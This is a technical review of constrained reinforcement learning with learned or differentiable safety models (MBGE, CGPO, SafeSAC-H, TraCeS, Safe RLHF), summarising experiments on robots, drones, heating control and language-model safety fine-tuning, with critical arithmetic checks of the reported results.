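Low and colleagues tested MBGE, which passes a trajectory classifier's gradient back through the transition model, on two continuous tasks in which harm depends on history. On a grid, this gradient reaches the policy only through relaxed samples. The pathwise estimator doesn't need that approximation in a continuous task, where small changes are possible, such as shifting a path by a centimetre or cooling a room by a tenth of a degree.

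### Navigation and heating

In the navigation task, an agent crosses a plane towards a goal and loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal. A dirty zone 2.5 units wide and 10 units long lies between the start and the goal, and a trajectory is harmless if it spends fewer than two time steps there.

In the heating task, the agent controls the flow of warm air into a set of connected rooms. The reward favours 21.75°C, the midpoint of a comfort range from 20°C to 23.5°C. One room is a server room, which the designer's model leaves out. It may exceed 21°C for no more than one consecutive step. The reward therefore encourages the agent to heat this room into the harmful range above 21°C, although any temperature between 20°C and 21°C would satisfy both the comfort range and the server room's limit.

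Low and colleagues set a target of 95% harmless trajectories in both tasks, did five training runs of 5,000 epochs, and compared the policies from the last 200 epochs of each run. They measured actual harm, using the true rule instead of the classifier's estimate.

| Method | Navigation | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Highest reward, but harm in almost every trajectory | High reward, but always over the limit |
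| Score-function version | Less reward than MBGE, and never within the limit | No run converged to a good policy within the limit |
| MBGE | Reward near −95, almost always within the limit | Reward near −520,000, and most runs safe |

"Most" of five runs means three or four, so one or two heating runs ended with an unsafe policy. Low and colleagues do not explain these failures. Saturation is a plausible cause, because when a policy holds the server room at 21.75°C all day, the classifier predicts harm with near certainty and has almost no gradient.

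In one successful navigation run, the agent began heading for the goal through the dirty zone at about epoch 150, then found a path around the zone at about epoch 500. Assuming one multiplier update per epoch, the published learning rate could have raised the multiplier only from 1 to about 2 in that time. The classifier's gradient was evidently strong enough to steer the agent around the zone even with a small multiplier.

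The comparison with the score-function version is of limited value because that version uses the limit as its baseline, which is a poor choice when most trajectories are harmful. If 98% are harmful, subtracting the average output instead of the limit would reduce the variance about 45-fold, assuming the size of the policy's log-probability gradient is unrelated to the outcome. The failures show that a noisy version of the estimator is inadequate, but it might have worked with a better baseline.

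### What the environment has to provide

MBGE needs a transition model that is both known and differentiable. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, uses a simple example, a mass on a line with velocity v and position p. With a force f and time steps of 0.1 seconds, the update is

$$v' = v + 0.1\,(f-0.5v), \qquad p' = p + 0.1\,v' .$$

Increasing the force by 1 raises the next velocity by 0.1 and the next position by 0.01. A differentiable simulator records the operations that update the velocity and position of every joint and body, so backpropagation can compute derivatives like these. A conventional simulator may predict the same motion without providing derivatives, and a physical robot provides neither derivatives nor a formula for its motion.

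Deng compared these analytic gradients with PPO on four tasks, from the mass on a line to a robot arm with seven joints. The analytic version reached a set level of reward with 3.9 to 15.9 times fewer policy updates but only 1.07 to 4.3 times fewer simulator steps, so its advantage depends on which of the two takes more computation. On two tasks, just 20% of evaluation episodes reached the goal within the required tolerance. Deng chose smooth rewards and deterministic transitions, which favour the pathwise estimator, and none of the tasks involves contact forces.

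### Exploding and vanishing gradients

A change in an early action affects a late state through every step in between. The derivative of the late state with respect to that action is a product of Jacobians, the matrices that hold the derivatives of each state with respect to the one before. If each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.1, 100 steps multiply it by about 13,800. With a factor of 0.9, they multiply it by about 0.00003.

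Gradients can explode in one direction while vanishing in another. Suppose the Jacobian multiplies sideways deviations by 1.1 and forward deviations by 0.9 at each step. After 100 steps, the sideways derivative is about 500 million times the forward one. Clipping the gradient to a maximum length prevents a huge update, but it scales both directions equally, so the forward derivative still has almost no effect on the update.

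The policy also affects these factors, because it responds to each new state. Without control, an upright pole's small deviations grow, but a good controller makes them shrink. A tiny derivative is then accurate, because an early nudge has no lasting effect on the pole's position.

When harm depends on history, an early step in the dirty zone matters even if it does not affect the agent's later position. The classifier's hidden state gives the gradient a second route to that step. If the classifier's gates preserve the count of dirty steps, the gradient can travel from the classifier's output to step 5 without passing through the remaining 95 steps of the dynamics.

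A common remedy is to cut the trajectory into short windows and backpropagate only within each one. Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), an algorithm from 2022, does this and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the rewards after the window. This method suits rewards and costs that add up step by step. A trajectory classifier produces only one output, at the end of the trajectory, but a critic could estimate that output from the current state and the classifier's hidden state, which together contain everything it depends on. Low and colleagues did not try this.

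Deng varied the window length in a 100-step task where a mass has to avoid two circular obstacles. With a critic, the success rate was 0% for 10-step windows, 50% for 25-step windows and 100% for 50-step windows. An alternative that adds the recorded later rewards as constants succeeded 90% of the time with 10-step windows and 100% of the time with the two longer ones.

A constant has no derivative, so the alternative's updates ignore everything after the window. This works here because the reward depends on the distance to the goal at every step, so looking a short way ahead is enough. It would be a poor choice for harm that appears only after the window. The comparison used one run per setting, and three other runs with a critic and 25-step windows all reached full success, so the 50% figure may be due to chance.

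### Contacts and hard limits

When a robot's foot lands or a puck clips a post, the forces change abruptly. A small change in the policy can make the puck miss the post and end up somewhere very different. The pathwise estimator doesn't account for these jumps, or for the jumps in a yes-or-no measure of harm. Simple walls can also make the derivative uninformative. Several of Deng's tasks keep the object in bounds by resetting any position beyond the edge to the edge, so pushing harder against the edge doesn't change the object's position and the derivative is zero.

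Smoothing restores the gradient but changes the problem. Goloubentsev and Karpichina (2026), in *SNAPO*, replace the larger of two numbers with

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(a+b+\sqrt{(a-b)^2+1/k}\Bigr), \qquad k=50 .$$

If a and b are equal, this is about 0.07 too high. In the gas-storage example, the best policy for the hard limits lost 62% of its value when the authors evaluated it in the smoothed simulator. They work for a company that sells differentiation software, but this result counts against their method. A policy that meets a safety limit in a smoothed simulator may need an extra margin to meet it in the real system.

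Analytic gradients can still work in systems with contacts. Some of the walking and running robots below learned well, even though their feet repeatedly hit the ground.

### CGPO: a new price for every update

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, use simulator gradients to predict whether the next policy will meet the limit. Their algorithm is called Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO). Let g be the gradient of the return, q the gradient of the cost, and c the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. The algorithm looks for the change δ in the policy's parameters that solves

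$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c+q^\top\delta\le 0, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert^2\le r^2 .$$

The last condition keeps the step short, because a gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, and the prediction error can grow with the square of the step length. If no step of length r or less is predicted to meet the limit, the algorithm reduces the cost as fast as possible. If every such step is predicted to meet it, the algorithm follows the reward gradient. Otherwise, it solves for the best compromise between reward and cost. It shortens r when its predictions turn out to be poor.

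Suppose a policy has two parameters, with reward gradient g = (1, 0), cost gradient q = (1, 1) and maximum step length r = 0.2, and its cost is 0.1 below the limit. Following the reward gradient would give δ = (0.2, 0) and raise the cost by 0.2, which would exceed the limit by 0.1. The best step that stays within the limit is about (0.182, −0.082), which gains 9% less reward and raises the cost by exactly 0.1. The corresponding multiplier is about 0.31. CGPO computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so it has no running total that can lag behind the cost.

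The researchers added limits on position or velocity to four robot tasks in Brax, a differentiable physics simulator. They wrote the costs for these limits by hand. The table shows the percentage of updates that broke the limit, counting only updates made while the policy was close to it.

| Method | Simulator gradients | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier (PDO) | No | 12.0 | 64.4 | 74.6 | 51.8 |
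| Multiplier with a quadratic term (APPO) | No | 6.6 | 46.0 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Multiplier, full backpropagation | Yes | 24.0 | 67.9 | 61.6 | none |
| Multiplier, SHAC | Yes | 46.3 | 50.6 | 65.9 | 57.5 |
| CGPO | Yes | 4.0 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The missing value is for a method that never found a good policy within the limit. CGPO had the lowest rate on every task and needed the fewest simulator steps to converge. On Reacher, it needed 1.15 million steps, compared with 2.96 million for SHAC with a multiplier.

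The two methods that combine simulator gradients with an ordinary multiplier still violated the constraint in about a quarter to two-thirds of updates, so better gradients do not stop the multiplier from oscillating. APPO came close to CGPO on CartPole and the Ant without any simulator gradients, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from how an algorithm handles the constraint. MBGE uses the ordinary multiplier and might also benefit from handling the constraint differently.

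CGPO's predictions were less accurate on HalfCheetah than on a simple test function, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the simulator's poorer differentiability. Shortening the steps to compensate slows learning, so they suggest using better simulators or learned models instead.

### Flying a quadrotor past obstacles

Tan and colleagues trained a policy to fly a quadrotor drone and tested it in real flight. In training, the drone had to reach a target in a room with four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 m in radius. The policy receives the obstacles' positions and radii and chooses the thrust and rotation rates. Each update backpropagates the task cost and the safety cost through 256 simulated flights of 300 steps (9 seconds) each.

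The hand-written safety cost at each step is about 1 at the surface of the nearest obstacle, falls to 0.35 at a distance of 26 cm, and levels off near 2 deep inside. Averaging the cost over a flight would hide a brief collision, so the researchers use

$$C=\frac1\kappa\,\ln\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e^{\kappa c_t}\Bigr), \qquad \kappa=20,$$

which is close to the largest cost in the flight. If one step out of 300 has a cost of 1 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.003, but C is about 0.71. A similar formula then combines the 256 flights, and the multiplier keeps the result below 0.35. C separated collisions from safe flights almost perfectly, whereas the total cost did so much less reliably.

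The formula still allows brief closer approaches. A drone that stays 26 cm from an obstacle throughout has C = 0.35, and so does one that comes within about 11 cm for a single step and otherwise stays well away.

The researchers compared the methods in 10,240 simulated scenarios with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The table gives the minimum clearance from obstacles that the drone kept in 95% of flights. A negative clearance is a depth inside an obstacle. A lower task cost means smoother and more accurate flight.

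| Method | Collisions | Clearance | Goal reached | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 4 | 99.2% | −0.66 m | 100% | 0.34 |
| Fixed multiplier of 16 | 8.7% | −0.04 m | 67.9% | 6.76 |
| Fixed multiplier of 32 | 0.3% | 0.08 m | 19.4% | 12.05 |
| Adjusted multiplier | 0.4% | 0.02 m | 100% | 1.17 |
| Earlier method with a fixed penalty | 0% | 0.67 m | 100% | 1.70 |
| CGPO, total cost limit of 5 | 4.1% | 0.04 m | 10.3% | 6.40 |
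| CGPO, total cost limit of 40 | 92.8% | −0.66 m | 97.7% | 0.52 |

The adjusted multiplier started at 8 and settled at 2.29. Fixing it at 4, above that final value, produced collisions in nearly every flight, so the final value alone cannot explain the safe behaviour. The high initial multiplier probably pushed the policy onto routes around the obstacles, and a lower one was enough to keep it there. Copying the final multiplier into a new run as a fixed penalty could therefore fail. This explanation also fits the advice of Low and colleagues to start the multiplier above zero.

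The earlier method, which uses a fixed penalty with a different formula, was safer in these scenarios. It never collided and stayed much further from the obstacles. Tan and colleagues emphasise that their policy had a 31% lower task cost, but its 2 cm clearance is measured from the drone's centre, so the frame of a real drone would hit the obstacle. The average C in these tests was also 0.57, well above the training limit of 0.35. The test flights were harder and twice as long as the training flights.

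When the researchers doubled the number of obstacles and placed them closer together, the policy with the adjusted multiplier reached the goal in 99% of scenarios, compared with 58% for the fixed penalty. However, a simulated drone can fly through an obstacle and still reach its goal. In the worst 5% of flights, the drone went at least 19 cm into an obstacle with the adjusted multiplier and at least 38 cm with the fixed penalty. CGPO's poor results are less conclusive than they look because the researchers tried only two limits, and one between 5 and 40 might have worked better.

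The same policy then flew a physical drone without further training. The drone entered no obstacles in a small set of test flights. On a course of 12 waypoints around four obstacles, it reached all 12 and completed 11 legs without a collision, but went as far as 8 cm into an obstacle on the remaining leg. The obstacles in the policy's input were virtual cylinders, with physical objects standing in for them, and a motion-capture system helped track the drone. The flights therefore test whether the policy transfers to real hardware, but not whether a drone could detect the obstacles itself.

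### Rules about sequences

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025), like MBGE, handles requirements that depend on history. A designer writes a formula such as "the torso always stays above this height, and the robot speeds up and later stops". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as conditions become true or false. The policy receives the automaton's state as an input, so unlike MBGE's policy, it can respond to what has already happened.

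The automaton normally jumps from state to state, which blocks the gradient. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore replace each yes-or-no condition with a probability. If g measures how far a condition is from its threshold, the condition is true with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The automaton then has a probability of being in each state, and matrix multiplication updates these probabilities at every step.

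This approximation can mislead if the probabilities change too gradually. Suppose a formula forbids two or more steps in a dirty zone, and an agent spends 100 steps about 3.9 m outside it. With g in metres, each step has a 2% probability of counting as dirty. The automaton treats the steps as independent, so it assigns a 60% probability of violation to a path that never touches the zone. Measuring g in decimetres would remove the error, but the gradient would then almost vanish except near the edge, as it does for a steep classifier.

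The researchers tested four simulated robots with five runs each. They scored policies from 0 to 1, approximating the probability of satisfying the formula. On the CartPole, the methods with simulator gradients learned policies that scored above 0.8 within 20 million steps. PPO failed in one run and another standard algorithm failed in all five, even after 100 million steps. Simulator gradients also helped with legged robots, where contacts are frequent. When the researchers gave SHAC and a related algorithm the original yes-or-no rewards, both mostly did worse than PPO, so smoothing the formula was essential.

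The formula here is the training objective, with no separate limit or multiplier. It combines safety with the task, so a reader cannot tell from a score of 0.8 whether the remaining failures are harmless, such as never reaching the required speed, or dangerous, such as falling. As with other hand-written formulas, the designer must also know the rule in advance.

### Safeguards that let gradients through

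*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that correct unsafe actions before the simulator executes them. The safe actions come from a specification or from a calculation based on a model of the dynamics, not from labelled behaviour. The simplest safeguard substitutes the nearest safe action. If safe actions lie between −1 and 1, it substitutes 1 whether the policy chooses 1.5 or 1.6, so the gradient is zero and the policy may never learn to choose a safe action itself.

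One remedy is to penalize the distance between the chosen and executed actions. Another safeguard, the ray mask, shrinks every action towards the centre of the safe set, so that any change in the chosen action changes the executed one.

Walter and colleagues tested both safeguards with SHAC on three tasks, with ten runs each. On a simulated quadrotor, the average return was −157 without a safeguard, −333 with the nearest safe action and −251 with the ray mask. With the distance penalty added, the nearest-action safeguard performed as well as training without a safeguard. On the pendulum, two of ten runs with the nearest safe action got stuck, compared with one without a safeguard. The reported averages leave out stuck runs, which makes the less reliable methods look better.

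The third task was to manage a household's battery and heat pump under noisy conditions. SHAC without a safeguard returned −114,164, far below PPO's −2,739, so noise can cancel the usual advantage of simulator gradients. A safeguard can recover much of this loss, as the ray mask improved SHAC's return to −8,793. On the pendulum, training took about five times as long with the nearest-safe-action safeguard and ten times as long with the ray mask, because the program solves optimisation problems at every step.

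### Learned dynamics models

If no differentiable simulator exists, a neural network can learn the transition function from experience. The network's predictions will contain errors, and the errors in its derivatives can be far larger. Suppose the true next state is s + a, and the network predicts s + a + 0.01 sin(100a). The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its derivative with respect to a is 1 + cos(100a), which varies between 0 and 2, while the correct value is always 1. Checking the accuracy of a model's state predictions is therefore not enough to establish that its gradients are safe to use.

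Jayant and Bhatnagar's *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (NeurIPS 2022) avoids this problem by using a learned model only to generate trajectories. The model consists of several networks with different random starting weights, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. PPO-Lagrangian then trains on the imagined trajectories without differentiating through the model, using a cost that the designer still supplies.

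On Safety Gym tasks, this approach needed a third to a quarter as much real experience as ordinary PPO-Lagrangian and reduced total hazard violations by about 60%. Some of that reduction occurs because an agent with less real experience has fewer opportunities to commit violations.

Prediction errors accumulate over a trajectory, so imagined trajectories have to be short, and short trajectories underestimate the total cost. If an agent incurs a cost of 0.05 per step, a 1,000-step episode costs 50, but an imagined trajectory of 100 steps costs only 5. With a limit of 25, the multiplier would fall even though the policy's real cost is twice the limit. Jayant and Bhatnagar add a tuning parameter to correct for the underestimate. Scaling the limit down to 2.5 would work in this example, but not if most of the cost occurs late in the episode.

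Other methods do differentiate through a learned model, often called a world model. DreamerV3, which Deng describes, trains a policy this way and performs well on a wide range of control tasks, but without safety constraints. Dai and colleagues tried the approach with constraints, replacing CGPO's simulator with a two-layer network on two non-differentiable tasks. The policies improved while respecting the limits, although training took more time and computation. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple network gives imprecise gradients.

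That result shows that CGPO can work without a differentiable simulator, but the costs were again hand-written. Replacing MBGE's known transition model with a learned one would be a harder test, because MBGE's safety gradient would then combine derivative errors from two networks, the transition model and the trajectory classifier.

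## Learned safety models without a differentiable environment

MBGE needs derivatives of the environment, and the derivatives of a learned transition model can be badly wrong even when its predictions are good. Low and Kumar removed this requirement in 2024 with a safety model that still learns from labelled trajectories but also produces a cost for every step. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm that needs only samples from the environment can use these costs as if a designer had written them.

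### A cost for every step

The safety model is again a GRU. At step t it takes the state, the action and the hidden state h_t, which summarises everything before that step, and outputs a factor p_t between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the product of the factors. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\hat P(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{T}p_t, \qquad -\ln\hat P(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\tilde c_t, \qquad \tilde c_t=-\ln p_t .$$

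The surrogate cost c̃_t is never negative, and it is close to zero when the step adds almost no evidence of harm.

In the carpet example, three steps with the box tear the carpet. The model might give those steps factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.02. Their surrogate costs are 0.01, 0.05 and 3.91, and the trajectory has a 1.9% predicted probability of being safe. The third step may look just like the first in state and action, but its surrogate cost is far higher because h_t is different.

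The pair (s_t, h_t) therefore acts as an enlarged state that includes a learned counter. Low and Kumar also give h_t to the policy, so it can become more careful after the second step on the carpet, which MBGE's policy cannot do.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the product and the trajectory's label. The label applies only to the whole trajectory, so the model could equally assign the 0.02 to the first step. Labels for partial trajectories reduce this ambiguity. If the first two steps are labeled acceptable but the first three are not, the large cost belongs to the third step.

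*TraCeS*, the follow-up, defines each factor as the predicted probability that no violation has occurred by step t, divided by the same probability one step earlier. If the prediction falls from 0.97 to 0.30, the factor is 0.31 and the cost is 1.17. Low and colleagues describe these costs as surrogates that are useful for control, and do not claim to recover the true cost of each step.

Since no factor exceeds 1, the predicted probability of safety can never rise as a trajectory continues. This is appropriate for permanent harm, such as a torn carpet, but not for harm that the agent can undo, such as blocking a doorway with the box and later moving it.

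### Turning the constraint into a sum

Let d again be the tolerable share of harmful episodes. The constraint is E[P̂(τ)] ≥ 1 − d, and the average of a product is not a sum over steps. Jensen's inequality helps here. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[\hat P(\tau)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\ln \hat P(\tau)] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Bigr].$$

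A policy that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Bigr]\le -\ln(1-d)$$

therefore satisfies the original constraint too. The new constraint has the standard CMDP form, with a budget of 0.105 when the target is 90% safe episodes.

Like the constraint on −ln(1 − Ĉ) suggested for MBGE, this one can be much stricter than the original. Suppose 10% of trajectories score e^−7, or about 0.0009, and the rest score 1. The average score is just above 0.9, so the policy meets the 90% target. But the average surrogate total is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, nearly seven times the budget of 0.105. To stay within the budget, the policy may produce such trajectories only 1.5% of the time, which raises the effective target from 90% to about 98.5%.

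For the same 90% target, the surrogate constraint becomes stricter as the safety model becomes more confident. If every trajectory scores 0.9, the surrogate total is exactly the budget of 0.105, so the surrogate is no stricter than the target. If unsafe trajectories score 0.1, the policy may produce them only 4.6% of the time. *TraCeS* caps the cost of a single step at 7 to keep the arithmetic stable, but a trajectory with two such steps costs 14, which halves the tolerated share compared with one such step. Small errors also add up in long episodes. If 1,000 harmless steps each have a factor of 0.9999, together they use up 0.1 of the 0.105 budget.

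Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality is at most the variance of P̂ divided by 2ε², where ε is the smallest possible value of P̂. They acknowledge that this bound is loose. With ε = e^−7, the bound in the 10% example is about 54,000, while the actual gap is 0.59.

Discounting can break the guarantee in the other direction. *TraCeS* suggests discounted totals for continuing tasks, but with γ = 0.99, a cost of 7 at step 500 adds only 0.046 to the total. A policy could then meet the discounted budget while violating the original constraint late in many episodes.

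The Jensen step can also be avoided, at least in theory. Let P̂_t be the product of the factors up to step t, with P̂_{−1} = 1, and let the cost of each step be P̂_{t−1} − P̂_t, the amount by which predicted safety falls. These costs sum to 1 − P̂(τ), so an ordinary limit of d on their average total is equivalent to the original constraint. This follows from the definitions, but neither paper tests it. It would probably work less well for very unsafe policies, because the total barely changes when they improve. Going from two disastrous steps to one lowers the logarithmic total from 14 to 7, while the total of these costs stays near 1. The logarithm makes partial improvement visible in the total, just as it relieved saturation in MBGE.

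### SafeSAC-H

Low and Kumar built their algorithm, SafeSAC-H, on soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that stores past experience and reuses it. SafeSAC-H trains two critics. One estimates the future reward after an action, and the other, Q_S, estimates the future sum of ln p_t. The policy then maximises

$$Q_R(s,h,a)+\lambda\,Q_S(s,h,a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s,h),$$

where the last term rewards randomness. The update reparameterises the action and differentiates the critics with respect to it. The gradient passes through one action and a learned network, so the derivatives of the environment never appear.

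The multiplier rises when the average surrogate cost per step, measured on recent experience, exceeds the budget divided by the number of steps. (The published pseudocode adds p_t to the safety critic's target where the derivation calls for ln p_t. This looks like a slip, but anyone reimplementing the method should use the logarithm.)

The experiments covered nine tasks. In three, a walking or running robot had to keep a moving average of its velocity below a threshold. In four, a ball or a car had to circle or run without being outside a safe zone for more than 15% of the last 20 steps. The two running tasks among these also had a speed limit. The other two were versions of MBGE's navigation and heating tasks.

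For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent learning without constraints, twice as many as MBGE used in its continuous tasks. A script labelled both the full trajectories and parts of them. The safety models reached 97–99% accuracy.

The target was for 90% of trajectories to be safe under the true rule. Over ten runs per task, SafeSAC-H learned safe policies with good returns, while plain SAC got higher returns but was unsafe. On Walker2d and Hopper, SafeSAC-H got higher returns than SAC during the first 200,000 steps. However, SafeSAC-H started with experience that the unconstrained agent had already collected, so this is not a fair comparison of learning speed.

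Removing h_t from the policy and the critics made results worse on Walker2d, Hopper and the car's circling task. On the other tasks, the version without h_t did reasonably well, probably because the history can often be inferred from the current state. For example, a robot that is running fast now was usually running fast a moment ago.

The second ablation kept the algorithm but adjusted the multiplier with the original constraint instead of the Jensen bound. It missed the 90% target in all seven robot and vehicle tasks. Low and Kumar conclude that this version underestimates the multiplier. Part of the reason may be that the bound is stricter than the target requires, which leaves a large margin for errors in the safety model. There is no such margin when the multiplier stops rising at a predicted 90%. If so, the bound works partly by accident, and a designer could get a similar margin by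 explicitly setting the target to 98%.

### TraCeS: neither the cost nor the limit is known

SafeSAC-H trains its safety model once, before the policy starts learning, while *TraCeS* keeps retraining its model as the policy learns. The policy produces new trajectories, an evaluator labels some of them, the model learns from all the labels collected so far, and PPO-Lagrangian uses the updated surrogate costs. In the paper's timings, this added about 4% to the running time of PPO-Lagrangian.

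The evaluator labels the trajectories whose surrogate total is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, choosing them this way kept the average cost below the limit in all twelve tasks tested. Choosing at random led to violations on the Hopper and in BallRun.

In these tasks, a trajectory is acceptable if its true cost is at most 25, but *TraCeS* receives neither the cost nor this limit. The table compares it with two methods that receive both, PPO-Lagrangian and a PID-controlled multiplier. Entries are average rewards over eight runs, with average costs in brackets.

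| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, informed | PID, informed | TraCeS | Trajectories labelled for TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 46.8 (29.4) | 43.2 (16.2) | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 (29.1) | 41.3 (22.8) | 41.1 (19.8) | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 17.9 (23.7) | 17.4 (11.3) | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 (28.3) | 14.9 (22.6) | 15.2 (11.9) | 4,341 |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 3,285 (12.8) | 2,885 (19.5) | 4,657 |
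| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 3,008 (3.6) | 2,373 (22.4) | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,357 (12.7) | 1,611 (17.1) | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,563 (14.0) | 2,211 (24.1) | 5,735 |
| AntRun | 684 (25.4) | 676 (22.6) | 591 (21.4) | 6,521 |
| BallRun | 580 (17.8) | 455 (3.7) | 457 (24.7) | 2,627 |
| CarRun | 578 (22.0) | 568 (14.8) | 568 (23.3) | 8,832 |
| DroneRun | 459 (33.2) | 450 (10.2) | 440 (13.6) | 3,494 |

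*TraCeS* kept the average cost below 25 in all twelve tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 25 in five tasks and PID control in one, even though both could measure the cost directly. Oscillation around the limit explains some of this. *TraCeS* also has a stricter target, so it should exceed an average of 25 less often. It aims to keep the cost at or below 25 in 90% of episodes, and the Jensen bound tightens that further, while the other two methods aim for an average cost of 25.

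On HalfCheetah, *TraCeS* had a lower reward than PPO-Lagrangian (2,373 against 3,008) and ten times the cost. It also had a lower reward and a higher cost on Ant and Walker2d. Over-caution cannot explain the lost reward, because an over-cautious agent would have had a lower cost. More likely, the learned costs penalised some harmless behaviour and missed some harmful behaviour.

The constraint limits the share of acceptable episodes, but the paper's main results give average costs instead. An average of 24.7 in BallRun could include many episodes above 25. The paper also tests other targets. A target of 50% gives a surrogate budget of 0.69, which in theory still tolerates only about 10% of trajectories at e^−7. Yet the average cost exceeded 25 in all four tasks tested at that setting, reaching 49.1 on the Hopper. Either the safety model missed violations or a few episodes had very high costs.

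*TraCeS* still performed well with fewer labels. With 1,000 trajectories per run, Walker2d's reward fell from 2,211 to 1,657, and most other tasks lost less. The method depended more on having labels within each episode than on the number of labeled trajectories. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, average cost rose to 50.8 on HalfCheetah and 26.6 on AntRun, while Ant and CarRun stayed under the limit.

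Wrong labels are a bigger worry if people supply them. Low and colleagues expect label noise to make the method more cautious, and in AntRun, 10% wrong labels did lower both reward and cost. But in Hopper, 5% wrong labels raised the average cost from 18.0 to 33.9.

In the small study where a person labelled the HalfCheetah's falls, the researchers switched off the task reward, so the policy learned only from the safety signal. Over three runs, *TraCeS* avoided a fall in 66.7% of test episodes, RLSF in 50.0%, and a simpler method that estimates a cost and a threshold in 33.3%. The standard deviation for *TraCeS* was 17 percentage points, so the ranking is tentative. All three were far below 90%. Without a task reward, the study also could not test whether human labels are good enough to restrain a policy when the reward favours unsafe behaviour.

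### Language models: one cost for a whole answer

Language models fit the same framework. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the trajectory is the finished answer. The transition model is known exactly, since it only appends the token. But tokens are discrete and come from a vocabulary of many thousands, so MBGE's pathwise gradient would need a relaxed sample at every position. In practice, researchers use PPO and similar methods, which don't need to differentiate through the text.

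Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced constrained fine-tuning with a learned cost. They extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model trains on the learned reward. A single comparison mixes two questions, because a detailed answer to a request for help with a crime may be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Safe RLHF asks the questions separately. One round works as follows:

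1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. PPO trains the language model with a multiplier, using both learned models.

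For a pair in which answer y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model C minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(s_1C(y_1)\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(s_2C(y_2)\bigr),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two put unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so the multiplier has a meaningful level to aim at. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier instead, harmlessness improved much less.

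PPO receives the cost on the last token, and every earlier token has a cost of zero. The total cost is then already a sum over steps, so the constraint needs no factorisation or Jensen bound. A critic can learn to predict the final cost from the text so far because the text, unlike a robot's current position, contains the whole history.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer, then relaxed it to a limit on the average of C. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The average of an unbounded score does not measure how often answers are harmful. For example, two harmless answers that each score −3 and one harmful answer that scores 6 meet a limit of 0, even though a third of the answers are harmful.

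The multiplier update works on the logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-d).$$

This keeps λ above zero but makes it slow to rise from a low value. With the published α = 0.04 and an average cost 3 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.13 but from 0.1 to only 0.101.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small model that followed instructions but often gave harmful answers, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. On the Elo scale used in chess, human judges rated the final model 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness.

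New prompts, new labels and retrained cost models contributed to this along with the multiplier. A separate comparison better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the best weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusted multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

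The cost models ranked pairs correctly about 75% of the time, and their accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in later rounds. Some of the error comes from the labels, as crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 66.5% of safety judgements. They agreed even less often, 61.7% of the time, when they gave a single overall preference.

### From PPO to group comparisons

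Later work changed many parts of this scheme. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended it to models that take images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returned to a fixed penalty. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), other groups replaced the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs, and one group recast the problem as supervised learning. That paper's method balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

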